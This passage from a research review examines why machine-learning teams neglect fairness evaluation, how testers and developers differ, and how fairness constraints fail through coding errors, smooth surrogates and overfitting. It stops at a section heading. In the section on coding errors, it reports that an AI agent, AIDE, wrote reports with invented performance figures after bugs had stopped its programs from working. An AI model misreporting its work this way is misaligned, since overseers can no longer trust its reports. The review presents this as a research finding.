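All of these figures also come from people describing their own work or organisation. Executives and chief information officers have some reason to describe them favourably, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that surveys tend to attract overly positive answers. A stronger study would ask for the test results as well and record the tolerance of any fairness constraint, which none of these surveys does.

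## Why do teams give fairness evaluation low priority?

Practitioners most often say that features, performance and deadlines come first. Many also say that managers rarely ask for fairness work or reward it. The evidence is strongest for these two reasons. It is weaker for four others: missing data on protected attributes, the lack of an agreed definition or pass mark, limited knowledge of metrics, and tools that do not suit the work. It is weakest for fear that a recorded failure could create legal liability.

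An obstacle to fairness evaluation does not always explain why teams give evaluation low priority, because a team that cared about fairness might work around missing data or a poor tool. This ranking is therefore not based only on the number of complaints. Most of the research covers fairness work in general or responsible AI, which also includes privacy, transparency and safety, so applying it to fairness constraints takes some inference.

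### Deadlines and features

Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees how they balance fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. When they had to choose between fairness and missing features, 16 people, not necessarily the same ones, put the features first. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the study probably attracted fewer fairness enthusiasts than most studies do.

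Teams seem to neglect fairness evaluation more than other fairness work. An engineer in Ecuador described an image recognition model that kept making mistakes with dark-skinned people because its US data did not match the local population. The company tried to balance its data and had its own team to create and label more, but "we don't measure fairness", the engineer said, because the main concern was performance. Across the 26 interviews, seven people used data techniques such as rebalancing to promote fairness, while only two or three (the paper gives both figures) used explicit fairness metrics. Better data can also improve a model's overall performance, which the client wants anyway, whereas a fairness check improves nothing by itself and the product will run without it.

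Lack of time is only a partial explanation. When Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 participants what makes fairness hard to identify and apply, only one named it. Yet several put deadlines first when asked about priorities. These answers are compatible, because a team that never planned a fairness check would not notice that it was short of time for one.

Time pressure affects practitioners who try to evaluate fairness. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the relevant survey question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The 2026 review of 161 papers, also led by Wesley Deng, describes practitioners who had to work within timetables and budgets set by product teams. Some said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial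 tests for bias.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. The complaint is widespread and has lasted since 2019, but this count doesn't measure how many companies it applies to. A paper could count because a few of its participants raised the issue, and many of those participants had a stake in it because they specialised in responsible AI.

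Low priority can also be reasonable, because a fairness evaluation would waste time if a model's errors don't affect some groups more than others. Some of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees worked on wireless communication, remote sensing or agriculture, where a model may make no decisions about people. One researcher on smart cities had written a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all types of road, which is a sensible test of accuracy but does not compare groups of people.

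A team may not know whether fairness matters for its system without checking. If a traffic model is less accurate in poorer districts and the city uses it to schedule buses, residents there get worse service. A short assessment of who the system affects would often answer the question, and takes much less work than a full evaluation.

The lack of a fairness requirement does not show that fairness is irrelevant to a project. One developer told Boufaied and colleagues that there had been no trade-off because "we didn't have a requirement for fairness", but this developer worked in computer vision and described a data set that came mostly from Hispanic people.

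### Weak support from managers

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest early evidence on management. It draws on interviews with 35 people on 25 product teams and a later survey of 267 practitioners. In the survey, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, while 21% said it prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal". Most interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward fairness work, and they often did it in their own time. The researchers had sought out teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, so these interviewees may have been unusually motivated, and other teams probably had even less support.

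The survey by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues links demand to testing more directly. Of 24 respondents asked what influences the decision to test for fairness, 22 said stakeholder demand was important. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 were unsure. The numbers are small, and most people abandoned the survey before the end, but the results fit what practitioners say in interviews.

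Employees have little incentive to run a fairness check that their managers haven't asked for, because it could delay the launch and won't visibly improve the product if the system passes. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports that leaders often resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or hold up a release, and that some practitioners choose better-resourced projects instead. Startups find it especially hard to spare people. In a 2019 study by Metcalf and colleagues, which the review cites, organisations told some practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases.

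Unclear responsibility makes this worse. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, and very few described a clear division of responsibility for harms. Organisations often set no requirements about harm. Practitioners could report a problem, but whoever commissioned the model usually decided whether to release it.

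Expertise does not make up for a lack of support. The interviewee with the most developed fairness process in Boufaied and colleagues' study was a data science manager who used Fairlearn and several fairness metrics. Even this manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement.

Support has improved since 2019, as companies have created specialised roles for responsible AI. But the most recent studies in the review still found teams short of staff, and practitioners reported a large gap between their staffing and that of core development. The evidence for lack of support as a reason is nearly as strong as the evidence for deadlines, and the two overlap because managers set many of the deadlines.

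### Missing data on protected attributes

A developer might know which group each person in the training data belongs to, but not know this about the people who use the finished system. A team can therefore have enough data to build a fairness constraint but not enough to check outcomes.

Holstein and colleagues reported in 2019 that most methods for auditing fairness assumed a company knew each person's sex or race, but many of their interviewees' teams had such information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. Companies that made products for US schools, for example, generally could not collect it because of privacy law or the policies of schools and districts.

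A few teams tried to work with the coarser data but quickly gave up, citing a lack of time and resources. One interviewee explained that a school's overall make-up could mislead a team, because only the gifted or remedial pupils might use the product. Another team, which worked on automated hiring, built a tool to estimate people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but decided not to use it. Interviewees worried that such estimates could introduce new biases.

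The lending example shows how much damage wrong labels can do. The lender approves 50% of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 35% of the 400 in group B. Suppose a tool puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. The lender would then see these figures:

| Group according to the tool | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
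| A | 880 | 428 | 48.6% |
| B | 520 | 212 | 40.8% |

The real gap of 15 percentage points would look like a gap of about eight, so a lender with a tolerance of ten points would wrongly conclude that its model passes.

Practitioners gave this reason themselves, and the abandoned audits are unusually direct evidence that it stops teams from checking fairness. Holstein and colleagues also asked roughly two thirds of their survey respondents whether they would want tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic data, and 70% of those asked said such tools would be at least very useful.

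It is less clear how much missing demographic data explains the low priority of fairness evaluation today. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues still lists limits on collecting and using demographic data as a difficulty in finance. In Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, 12 of 26 people named data as a challenge in applying fairness, but they mostly meant unbalanced or unsuitable data and restricted access. Missing protected attributes probably explain a good deal of the low priority in lending and education, but less where a company can collect them or ask volunteers to supply them.

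### No agreed definition or pass mark

If the lender's tester reports a gap of 15 points and nobody has set a tolerance, the developers can accept the figure and move on. The tester then has little reason to measure the gap again.

Four of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed named definitions and metrics as a challenge in applying fairness, and two named unclear definitions as a challenge in validating it. One said that fairness "took different meanings across team". Ten said their organisation had no official documentation of fairness requirements. The researchers argue that ambiguity leads to poorly specified requirements, which in turn lead to weak evaluation. This is a plausible inference, but the practitioners mostly described the ambiguity, not its effect on priorities.

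Holstein and colleagues found a related problem in products that do not hand out loans or jobs. Several teams had looked in the research literature for a fairness metric but often found none that suited them. Comparing approval rates, for example, does not help a team whose image captions call female doctors nurses. Only about a quarter of survey respondents saw the questions about metrics. Of those, 23% said it was at least very accurate that their team had fairness metrics or performance indicators, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests.

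The lack of a definition helps to explain why fairness work in general goes untested, but it explains unchecked constraints less well, because a constraint's tolerance gives testers a pass mark. If testers know the tolerance and still don't check the constraint, the team must have some other reason.

### Limited knowledge of metrics

According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 papers (a separate count from the one on priority) found that even practitioners with responsible AI duties often lack the expertise they need. In fairness testing, many people did not understand the difference between common metrics such as disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity.

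Two experiments show what can happen when such people try to evaluate a model. In the 2022 study, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to predict which students in Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring, then tried the toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while thinking aloud.

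Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, and none of those seven considered whether other details about a student might act as substitutes for the attributes. Deleting a sensitive attribute can leave the gap between groups as wide as before, and if the team also deletes it from the test data, nobody can see the gap.

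Most participants also copied code directly from tutorials. Only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would mean.

Balayn and colleagues found a different mistake among their 30 practitioners, ten of whom had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. All 30 worked through how they would build a model to predict hospital readmissions. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the same two toolkits and did a second task, predicting how much people would use medical services.

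Twelve of the 30 took the toolkits at face value. They applied every available fairness metric without considering what each one meant, and declared a model satisfactory if certain values, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough. The habit was less common among people with more experience of fairness:

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
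| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

Running every metric is a reasonable way to explore a model, but treating the results as a final judgment is a problem because a long enough list will usually include a definition of fairness that the model satisfies. People who had learned about fairness from researchers or interdisciplinary teams did better, and all ten of them judged their choices by the model's specific use. The contact may have helped them, or more critical people may have sought it out.

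These experiments are good evidence that limited knowledge leads to bad checks, but weaker evidence that it leads teams to give checks low priority. Participants worked alone on tasks researchers had chosen, and they knew someone was watching. The toolkits also increased attention to fairness. The newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study did not naturally think about fairness in the first task, but after the tutorial they discussed unfair results and trade-offs between metrics.

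A lack of knowledge could still lower the priority of checking in two ways. First, people may think there is nothing left to check. This could be true of someone who thinks that deleting a column has solved the problem, and of the practitioners in Boufaied and colleagues' study, at least 11 of the 26, who judged fairness by ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. This link is an inference from their behaviour. Second, people may not try to deal with harms because they don't know how. Many of Balayn and colleagues' participants who admitted that they lacked this knowledge said that they made no effort for that reason.

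Few people seem to skip fairness checks because they are confident that their products are fair. About half of the respondents Holstein and colleagues asked said their team had never found a fairness problem in its products, but 80% of these suspected they might have missed some.

### Tools that do not fit the work

More than 100 papers in the 2026 review describe tools, guidelines or policies for responsible AI that are too general for the work people actually do. Fairness toolkits were mostly designed for models that sort people into categories. They offer less help with recommendation systems, and very little with chatbots, where whether an answer is harmful may depend on the whole conversation.

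In the tutoring experiment, seven of the 11 participants first set up the task as predicting a number. Five of the seven switched to sorting students into categories after they saw that the toolkits supported this better. The switch could hide a difference between groups from a fairness check. For example, if the original model underestimated girls' grades by one point, a version that predicted only pass or fail could reveal the error only for girls near the pass mark.

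Practitioners clearly said they wanted better tools, and ten of the 11 said a toolkit would have to fit easily into their existing work before their employer would adopt it. But the claim that poor tools lower the priority of fairness evaluation is mostly an inference. It is a weak one for ordinary decisions such as loans, because a tester can check outcomes by comparing two approval rates in a spreadsheet. The review also reports complaints that toolkits concentrate on model outputs and neglect earlier stages of development, but outputs are what an outcome check measures. Poor tools are a better explanation for why teams neglect fairness evaluation in chatbots, or skip implementation checks, which depend on how each team wrote its code.

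Some practitioners might reply that a good outcome check makes an implementation check unnecessary. The closest example in these studies is a manager of adaptive learning software whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed. The manager's team evaluated the whole system's effects on students, much as a drug trial measures a drug's effects on patients, and did not monitor individual models for unfairness. The manager was not discussing fairness constraints, but one could likewise argue that if the results are fair, it matters little how the code achieved this.

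The argument is sound if the team measures the same difference that the constraint limits, has data on enough people in each group, and repeats the measurement when the system or its users change. Any coding mistake that affected people would then eventually appear in the results. The argument fails if the company has told a client or regulator that a particular constraint is in operation, since good results could be due to luck. It also fails if the team has no data on protected attributes, because the team then cannot check outcomes. Such a team has more reason to inspect the code, which may be its only way to find a mistake.

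### Fear of legal liability

Suppose the lender tests its model, records the 15-point gap and keeps using the model. A rejected applicant who later sued could use the record to argue that the lender knew about the gap and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lender not to run the test, or not to write down the result.

This reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence that it deters testing. It is not among the challenges that Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees described, and neither toolkit study reports a participant who avoided a test because of it. In the 2022 survey by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 21 of 27 people said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness problem, more than chose business or reputation experts. The survey does not show what those experts would advise.

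The evidence for fear of bad publicity is somewhat better. Holstein and colleagues had trouble recruiting because many of their contacts strongly feared that their team's or company's name would leak to the press. A participant in Balayn and colleagues' study worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to changing a model's decisions to make them fairer. But the contacts were avoiding interviews and the participant was worried about correcting a bias, so neither finding directly shows that fear of publicity discourages teams from testing for fairness.

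Legal risk can also raise the priority of evaluation. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners often cite existing or expected regulation to persuade their employers to invest in responsible AI. The effect may depend on what the law requires. Skipping a test is risky if the law requires one, but under a general ban on discrimination, a team may see a bad result as more dangerous than no result.

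The lack of direct evidence does not rule this reason out. A company that avoids written records of bias is unlikely to let its staff discuss the policy with researchers, and employees may not know why their lawyers rejected a test. Internal documents that emerge in court cases, or anonymous interviews with company lawyers, would be better sources of evidence.

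## Why might a tester's answer differ from a developer's?

No study seems to have directly tested why testers and developers might answer differently, and the difference in Baldwin and colleagues' survey (20% of testers, 33% of developers) may be due to chance. If the difference is real, several interview studies make some explanations more plausible than others, because they describe who tests for fairness and what makes it difficult.

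The nearest statistical comparison is between AI practitioners and lawmakers, rather than testers and developers. *AI Ethics* (2022) compares the two groups' views on ethics principles, using a survey of 99 people in 20 countries. Controlled experiments are rare across the field, making up only two of the 161 studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues.

### Four possible explanations

Testers' answers may differ from developers' because testers can usually see a model's inputs and outputs but not the objective used to train it. If lack of access is the obstacle, we would expect testers to compare results between groups often but evaluate fairness constraints rarely, and to evaluate constraints more often when they can read the training code.

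Companies may also divide the work, asking testers to check what users see, such as whether the application form works, and leaving the fairness constraint to the data scientists who chose it. Access would then make little difference, because testers would ignore the constraint until someone made it part of their job.

Testers may also have no written requirement to test against. They need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether a result is right. For an interest calculation, the oracle is the correct sum. Fairness is harder to test because a single rejected application does not show whether the example lender's model is fair, and a gap between groups counts as a failure only if it exceeds a tolerance that someone has set. A developer has to enter that tolerance to code the constraint, but a tester knows it only if someone passes it on. If this explanation is right, testers will evaluate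 the constraints whose tolerances appear in the requirements and miss the others.

Testers can improvise an oracle, but it may measure something other than the fairness constraint. A chatbot specialist interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues sent the system Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and considered it fair if the results were equal. The lender's tester could likewise change only the group on an application and see whether the decision changes. A model that ignores group membership would pass every such test, yet could still approve the two groups at rates 15 percentage points apart because the applicants differ in other ways. A model with a separate cut-off for each group could meet an equal opportunity constraint exactly, but it would fail the test for anyone whose score fell between the cut-offs, and the tester would report the constraint itself as a bug.

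Finally, developers may consider their own evaluation sufficient and hand over the model as finished. A tester would then have little reason to repeat the work, and could truthfully say that they do not evaluate fairness constraints. If this explanation is right, we would expect developers to report thorough checks, and testers to do less on the projects where developers have done them.

### Fairness testing at one software company

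*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on testers. It reports interviews conducted in June and early July 2024 at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four AI projects: a translator from sign language into Portuguese text, predictive models for the petroleum and energy industry, an educational use of large language models, and facial recognition.

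The conference abstract gives the number of interviewees as 25. The latest version of the paper gives 22, and its counts by role and by interview round both add up to 22. (Some percentages in the text still fit a total of 25, such as 8% for two people with disabilities.)

The researchers started with testers, whom they expected to be responsible for this work. They widened the study after learning that data scientists were testing models and data sets, programmers were testing individual pieces of code, and designers were looking for bias in the interfaces. The final group consisted of nine data scientists, four testers, four designers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager.

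Some interviewees tested how well a system worked for different people, such as those with different skin tones or reduced mobility. Others tested whether a model gave stable results on unfamiliar inputs, or whether the training data represented groups in balanced numbers. Only the tests on different people come close to checking outcomes, because a stable model can still be consistently worse for one group and balanced data do not guarantee equal results. Several interviewees said they had not thoroughly tested how large changes in the data, such as different lighting, would affect their models.

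Teams mostly used ad hoc methods. They tested a model, adjusted it and tested it again. Data scientists led this work, while testers typically helped by defining scenarios. To cover more cases, teams altered people's shirts, positions and hands in images, or generated artificial examples of groups missing from the original data. Some of this was closer to bias mitigation than to testing, because the new images went into the training set.

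A few interviewees used A/B tests, which compare a system's behaviour under different conditions, to look for bias against particular groups, but the metrics they named were general ones such as accuracy, precision and recall. One interviewee pointed out that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced. None of the quotations in the paper mentions a fairness constraint or a tolerance.

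The interviewees' main difficulties were unrepresentative data, pressure to deliver quickly, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, inexperience with testing AI, and models that behaved unpredictably. Most of these would affect people in any role. The lack of metrics comes closest to a missing test oracle, and one interviewee said it made bias hard to identify.

De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that data scientists and programmers do most of the fairness testing and that testers have little involvement, mainly because existing methods concentrate on data sets and model evaluation. This supports the division of labour explanation. But the study covers one company and only four testers, and the interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The researchers asked who was responsible for testing bias, but the paper does not break down the answers by role. They used a language model, GPT-4 Omni, to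 extract relevant passages from the transcripts. They compared a random 20% of the extracts with the originals, a check that would catch invented quotations but not passages the model had missed.

Two of the researchers later helped build a chat assistant for testers, described in *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025). It reviews test plans for fairness and suggests what to explore. The team built it because existing tools often require advanced expertise. It could help a tester who already has the job of testing fairness, but the tester couldn't use it to find a tolerance that the developers never wrote down.

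### Cooperation between teams

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Only two participants from model-building teams had received fairness requirements, and nine others said fairness was not yet a concern for them. These teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, so they usually did not feel responsible for testing fairness.

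Five participants said the model team's responsibility ended when it delivered a model evaluated for accuracy, but product teams in several organisations had no plan for testing the complete system. Some established software companies gave this testing to an existing quality assurance team that had never tested machine learning products. A tester there could easily know that a product contained a model but not know what it was supposed to achieve.

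Many of these model teams did not think fairness was theirs to test, which is evidence against the idea that testers hold back because developers have already done the work. In several organisations, other teams had less confidence in a model because they could not see how its builders had tested it. However, developers who build a fairness constraint may be more careful than the average model team, and the interviews are at least five years old.

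The study also shows how testers could lack access. In 18 of the 28 organisations, the model team ran the model itself and typically gave the product team only an interface to its predictions, so a tester on the product team would not see the training code. But the researchers do not report anyone giving this as a reason for skipping a fairness check.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers and product managers. Participants said that technical staff tended to judge fairness by a model's outputs, whereas people who worked with users or products looked for harms that users would notice. Testers who concentrate on what users see may also look for such harms, but the study included no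 testers, so it cannot confirm this.

Some participants made progress by giving their colleagues something specific to check. One product manager held meetings where the whole team examined the model's false positive and false negative rates. For each step in building the model, the product team supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a guideline for implementing it. A data scientist at a company that had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist worked with colleagues to add fairness questions to its privacy assessment, which every product team had to complete before launch. People from other teams then began asking about working on fairness. These cases suggest that fairness requirements work better when they are part of work people already have to do, although the researchers did not measure whether more testing followed.

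Developers may also treat one evaluation as enough, though the evidence for this is slight. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and found the answer. But this was a discussion about design, not a check of a constraint.

Developers can lack a test oracle too. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams completed workshops on measuring performance for different demographic groups. Most teams had no standard performance metric for their kind of system, and some that had invented new metrics could not agree on whether to use them. On a fraud detection project, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a more flexible one. The team let its customer choose the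 metric, and that customer was the company running the money-transfer service, not the people whose payments the model might wrongly flag.

Several of these teams had trouble obtaining demographic data because of their companies' privacy rules. Limited access and unclear requirements are therefore not unique to testers. These problems can explain why testers and developers answer differently only where developers have information that testers lack, such as the tolerance in a configuration file.

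### Which explanations does the evidence favour?

The lack of a written requirement is the explanation with the broadest support. Many of the practitioners interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues had no documented fairness requirements, and Nahar and colleagues found that even the people who built models rarely received any. Applying these findings to testers takes some inference, because neither study reports testers' answers separately.

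The division of labour is nearly as plausible an explanation, and the evidence for it is more directly about testers, although that evidence comes from a single company. The two causes probably reinforce each other, because quality assurance teams often take their tasks from the requirements, so nobody assigns them a constraint that the requirements leave out.

Limited access is a good explanation for why testers would skip implementation checks, but a less convincing explanation for why they would skip outcome checks, which can be done without the code. None of these studies compares testers who can see the training code with testers who cannot.

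The evidence is weakest for the idea that developers consider their own evaluation sufficient. Developers do seem to carry out most fairness tests. For example, a data science manager interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues described developers who both implemented fairness in the algorithms and added fairness metrics to the evaluation. But developers would also do this if fairness testing were simply part of their job, whether or not they thought a second check was worthwhile.

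### A study that could decide

A survey of one tester and one developer from each project could first establish whether their answers differ. The researchers would confirm from the code or documents that each model had a fairness constraint. They would then ask the tester and the developer separately whether they had checked the latest release against the constraint on data not used in training, and whether anyone else had. If the developer reported a check and the tester thought nobody had made one, the problem would be poor communication. The researchers would also ask the developers whether they had wanted a tester to repeat their work.

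In a survey that matches a developer with a tester on each project, the difference between roles comes only from projects where one had checked and the other had not. If only the developer had checked in 20% of projects and only the tester in 7%, a survey of about 125 projects would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An experiment could then separate the explanations. Every tester would receive the example lender's model and a set of decisions labelled with the applicants' groups, and would learn that the model had a fairness constraint. The researchers would randomly decide, separately for each item in this table, which testers also received it:

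| Extra item | Explanation it tests | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The training code and settings | Limited access | More testers evaluate the constraint |
| Instructions that make the model's fairness part of the tester's job | Division of labour | More testers evaluate the constraint |
| A written tolerance of five percentage points | No written requirement | More testers evaluate the constraint |
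| A developer's note that the model had passed | Developers' own checks | Fewer testers evaluate the constraint |

The researchers would record implementation checks and outcome checks separately, because access to the code might increase only implementation checks. They would also know that the real gap was 15 points, so they could count how many testers found the failure despite a reassuring note from the developer.

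People who know that researchers are watching may be unusually thorough. A large company could avoid this with a simpler trial on real projects that have fairness constraints. It would write the tolerance into the requirements of a random half of the projects, then count how many testers in each half checked the constraint before release.

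## How can a constraint fail after training, and what would a check need to show?

A tester who knows the tolerance still has to decide what to test, because no single check reveals every way a fairness constraint can fail. The table pairs each kind of failure with a check that would reveal it.

| Way of failing | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Coding error | Implementation check, including a trial on data with a known gap |
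| Training limits a smooth stand-in instead of the real gap | Outcome check using the actual yes-or-no decisions, even on the training data |
| Overfitting | Outcome check on data not used in training |
| Wrong or missing group labels | Comparison of the labels with what a sample of people report about themselves |
| Changed population | Monitoring |
| Subgroup that the constraint ignores | Outcome check for combinations of protected attributes |
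| Later change of cut-off, or human decisions | Outcome check on the final decisions, repeated after each change |

### Coding errors

A program can load a fairness library without constraining its model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, which examined 204 GitHub projects, describes one that used such a library only for a data-preparation function that has no effect on fairness. A tester who searched the code for the library's name would have wrongly passed the project.

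AI-written code can have the same problem. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two AI agents to build programs that detect skin cancer in photographs. They ran each agent seven times on each of four instructions. When the instruction was only to be fair towards skin tone, none of the seven programs from the agent AIDE measured fairness or read the skin-tone column. When the instruction named a specific gap to minimise, three of the seven measured it correctly. All seven did when the instruction also suggested methods, but the results were no fairer, and the programs often performed little better than chance on the darkest skin.

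In some runs a bug stopped every program from working, yet AIDE still wrote a report with invented performance figures. Both agents used models such as GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than newer ones, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. Even so, a tester should run the code rather than rely on a report.

One useful test is to train the model twice on artificial data with a known gap of, say, 20 percentage points, once with a tolerance of five points and once with a tolerance of 100. The strict setting should narrow the gap, and the loose one should leave it unchanged. If both settings produce the same model, the constraint is probably not connected to the training process.

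Using a protected attribute is not necessarily a coding error. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines (2026)* reports that 88.3% of the machine learning programs that language models generated for tasks such as credit scoring used a sensitive attribute to make predictions, and treats this as a measure of bias. Using the attribute breaks a rule that forbids it, but a constraint on outcomes may require it, for example to set a separate cut-off for each group.

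### A smooth stand-in for the real gap

Because the usual training methods cannot work directly with yes-or-no approvals, developers often replace each decision with a smooth curve.

Let u be the distance of an applicant's score above the lender's cut-off. The real decision is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. A common stand-in is the sigmoid curve:

φ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function φ rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the cut-off. The software averages φ within each group and limits the difference between the two averages.

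Suppose the example lender approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and every applicant's score is either 0.2 above the cut-off or 0.2 below it. The curve gives 0.55 to each approved applicant and 0.45 to each refused one, so the averages are:

Group A: 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.500

Group B: 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.485

The stand-in gap is 1.5 points, well within a five-point tolerance, but the real gap is 15.

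How far apart can the two gaps be? If φ is within γ of the real decision for every applicant, each group's average is within γ of its real selection rate. The errors in the two groups can point in opposite directions, so:

real gap ≤ stand-in gap + 2γ

In the lending example, γ is 0.45, and the formula guarantees only that the real gap is below 91.5 points. With a steeper curve, φ(50u) instead of φ(u), γ falls to about 0.00005, the stand-in gap becomes 15 points, and the constraint rules the model out.

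*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives an equivalent formula in different notation. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states a tighter one, with γ in place of 2γ, but it does not always hold. For example, if φ is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other, the stand-in gap is 80 points and γ is 0.1. The tighter formula would cap the real gap at 90 points, but the real gap is 100.

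Khatti and colleagues' experiments still show how much the steepness of the curve matters. They trained models on data about incomes and law students, with a limit on the impact ratio. The real decisions fell well short of the required ratio with the ordinary sigmoid, but matched it closely when the curve was 50 times steeper. The 2023 paper warns that very steep curves can make training harder because they are almost flat away from the cut-off, but Khatti and colleagues did not have this problem.

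Some older methods use a straight line instead of a curve. The popular method that Zafar, Valera and colleagues introduced in *Fairness Constraints* (2015) amounts to setting φ(u) = u. One applicant five units above the cut-off can then offset 50 who each miss it by 0.1. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) compared stand-ins on a small artificial data set and found that the straight line did not track the real gap accurately.

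A tester can easily detect this failure by recalculating the gap from the model's actual decisions, and the training data are sufficient for this check.

### Overfitting

A constraint can also hold for every real decision in the training data but fail on new applicants, because training favours models that happen to look fair on that data.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 applicants from each group, and a model approves about half of them. The standard error of the measured gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is:

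√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

Suppose the software compares 1,000 models, each with a true gap of eight points. Each has about a 9% chance of showing a gap of five points or less in the training data. If their errors are independent, around 90 will appear to meet a five-point tolerance. The software then picks the most accurate of the 90, and that model's gap on new applicants will be about eight points.

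More data reduce this risk, and a wider choice of models increases it. With n applicants per group and K candidate models, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the true gap of every model is within this distance of its training gap:

2 × √(ln(80K) / 2n)

For 1,000 applicants per group, the distance is 9.4 points for a single model and 19.1 points for a million. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. A neural network has too many possible versions to count, so researchers replace K with other measures of how closely a model can fit its data. Agarwal and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their constrained method in 2018.

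Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, measured how badly constraints overfit on four data sets. As a remedy, they tried fitting the model on half of the training data and using the other half to decide how strongly to enforce the constraints. Only a few numbers then depend on the second half, which leaves much less room for overfitting. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with violations in percentage points beyond the limit.

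| Data | Violation in training | Violation on test data | Test violation with the remedy | Test error without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | None | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3%, 37.8% |
| Crime in US communities | None | 2.2 | None | 17.3%, 19.9% |
| Income (Adult) | None | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6%, 16.9% |
| Matching business records | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2%, 22.1% |

For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in the United States, the model with the ordinary constraint still exceeded the limit by 3.8 points on test data, compared with 4.6 points for a model with no constraint. The remedy nearly eliminated the violation but raised the error rate by 2.5 points. It made no real difference on the business records data. Cotter and colleagues used neural networks that were more complex than necessary for COMPAS and Adult because such models overfit, so simpler models might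 do better.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found the same problem in neural networks whose training penalises unfairness. They proved that the possible error depends on how much information the model retains about its training data and on the sizes of the groups. For demographic parity, the possible error is smallest when the groups are equally large. For equalised odds, it depends most on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, which might be people in group B who would repay. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a fairness result carries over to the population only if the model does not adapt too closely to its data and no group is extremely small.

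Laakom and colleagues tried putting equal numbers of men and women in each batch of COMPAS training data. With 2,500 training cases, this cut the test gap from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one method, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for another. With 250 cases, the better method still had a gap of 4.2 points.

An outcome check reveals overfitting only if the test data are separate from the training data. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows (2026)* cites a count of 648 papers, across 30 scientific fields, in which information had leaked from test data into training. Such leakage makes fairness measurements as unreliable as accuracy measurements. Developers cause a milder version of this problem when they repeatedly adjust a model after looking at results on the same test data.

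### Wrong or missing labels

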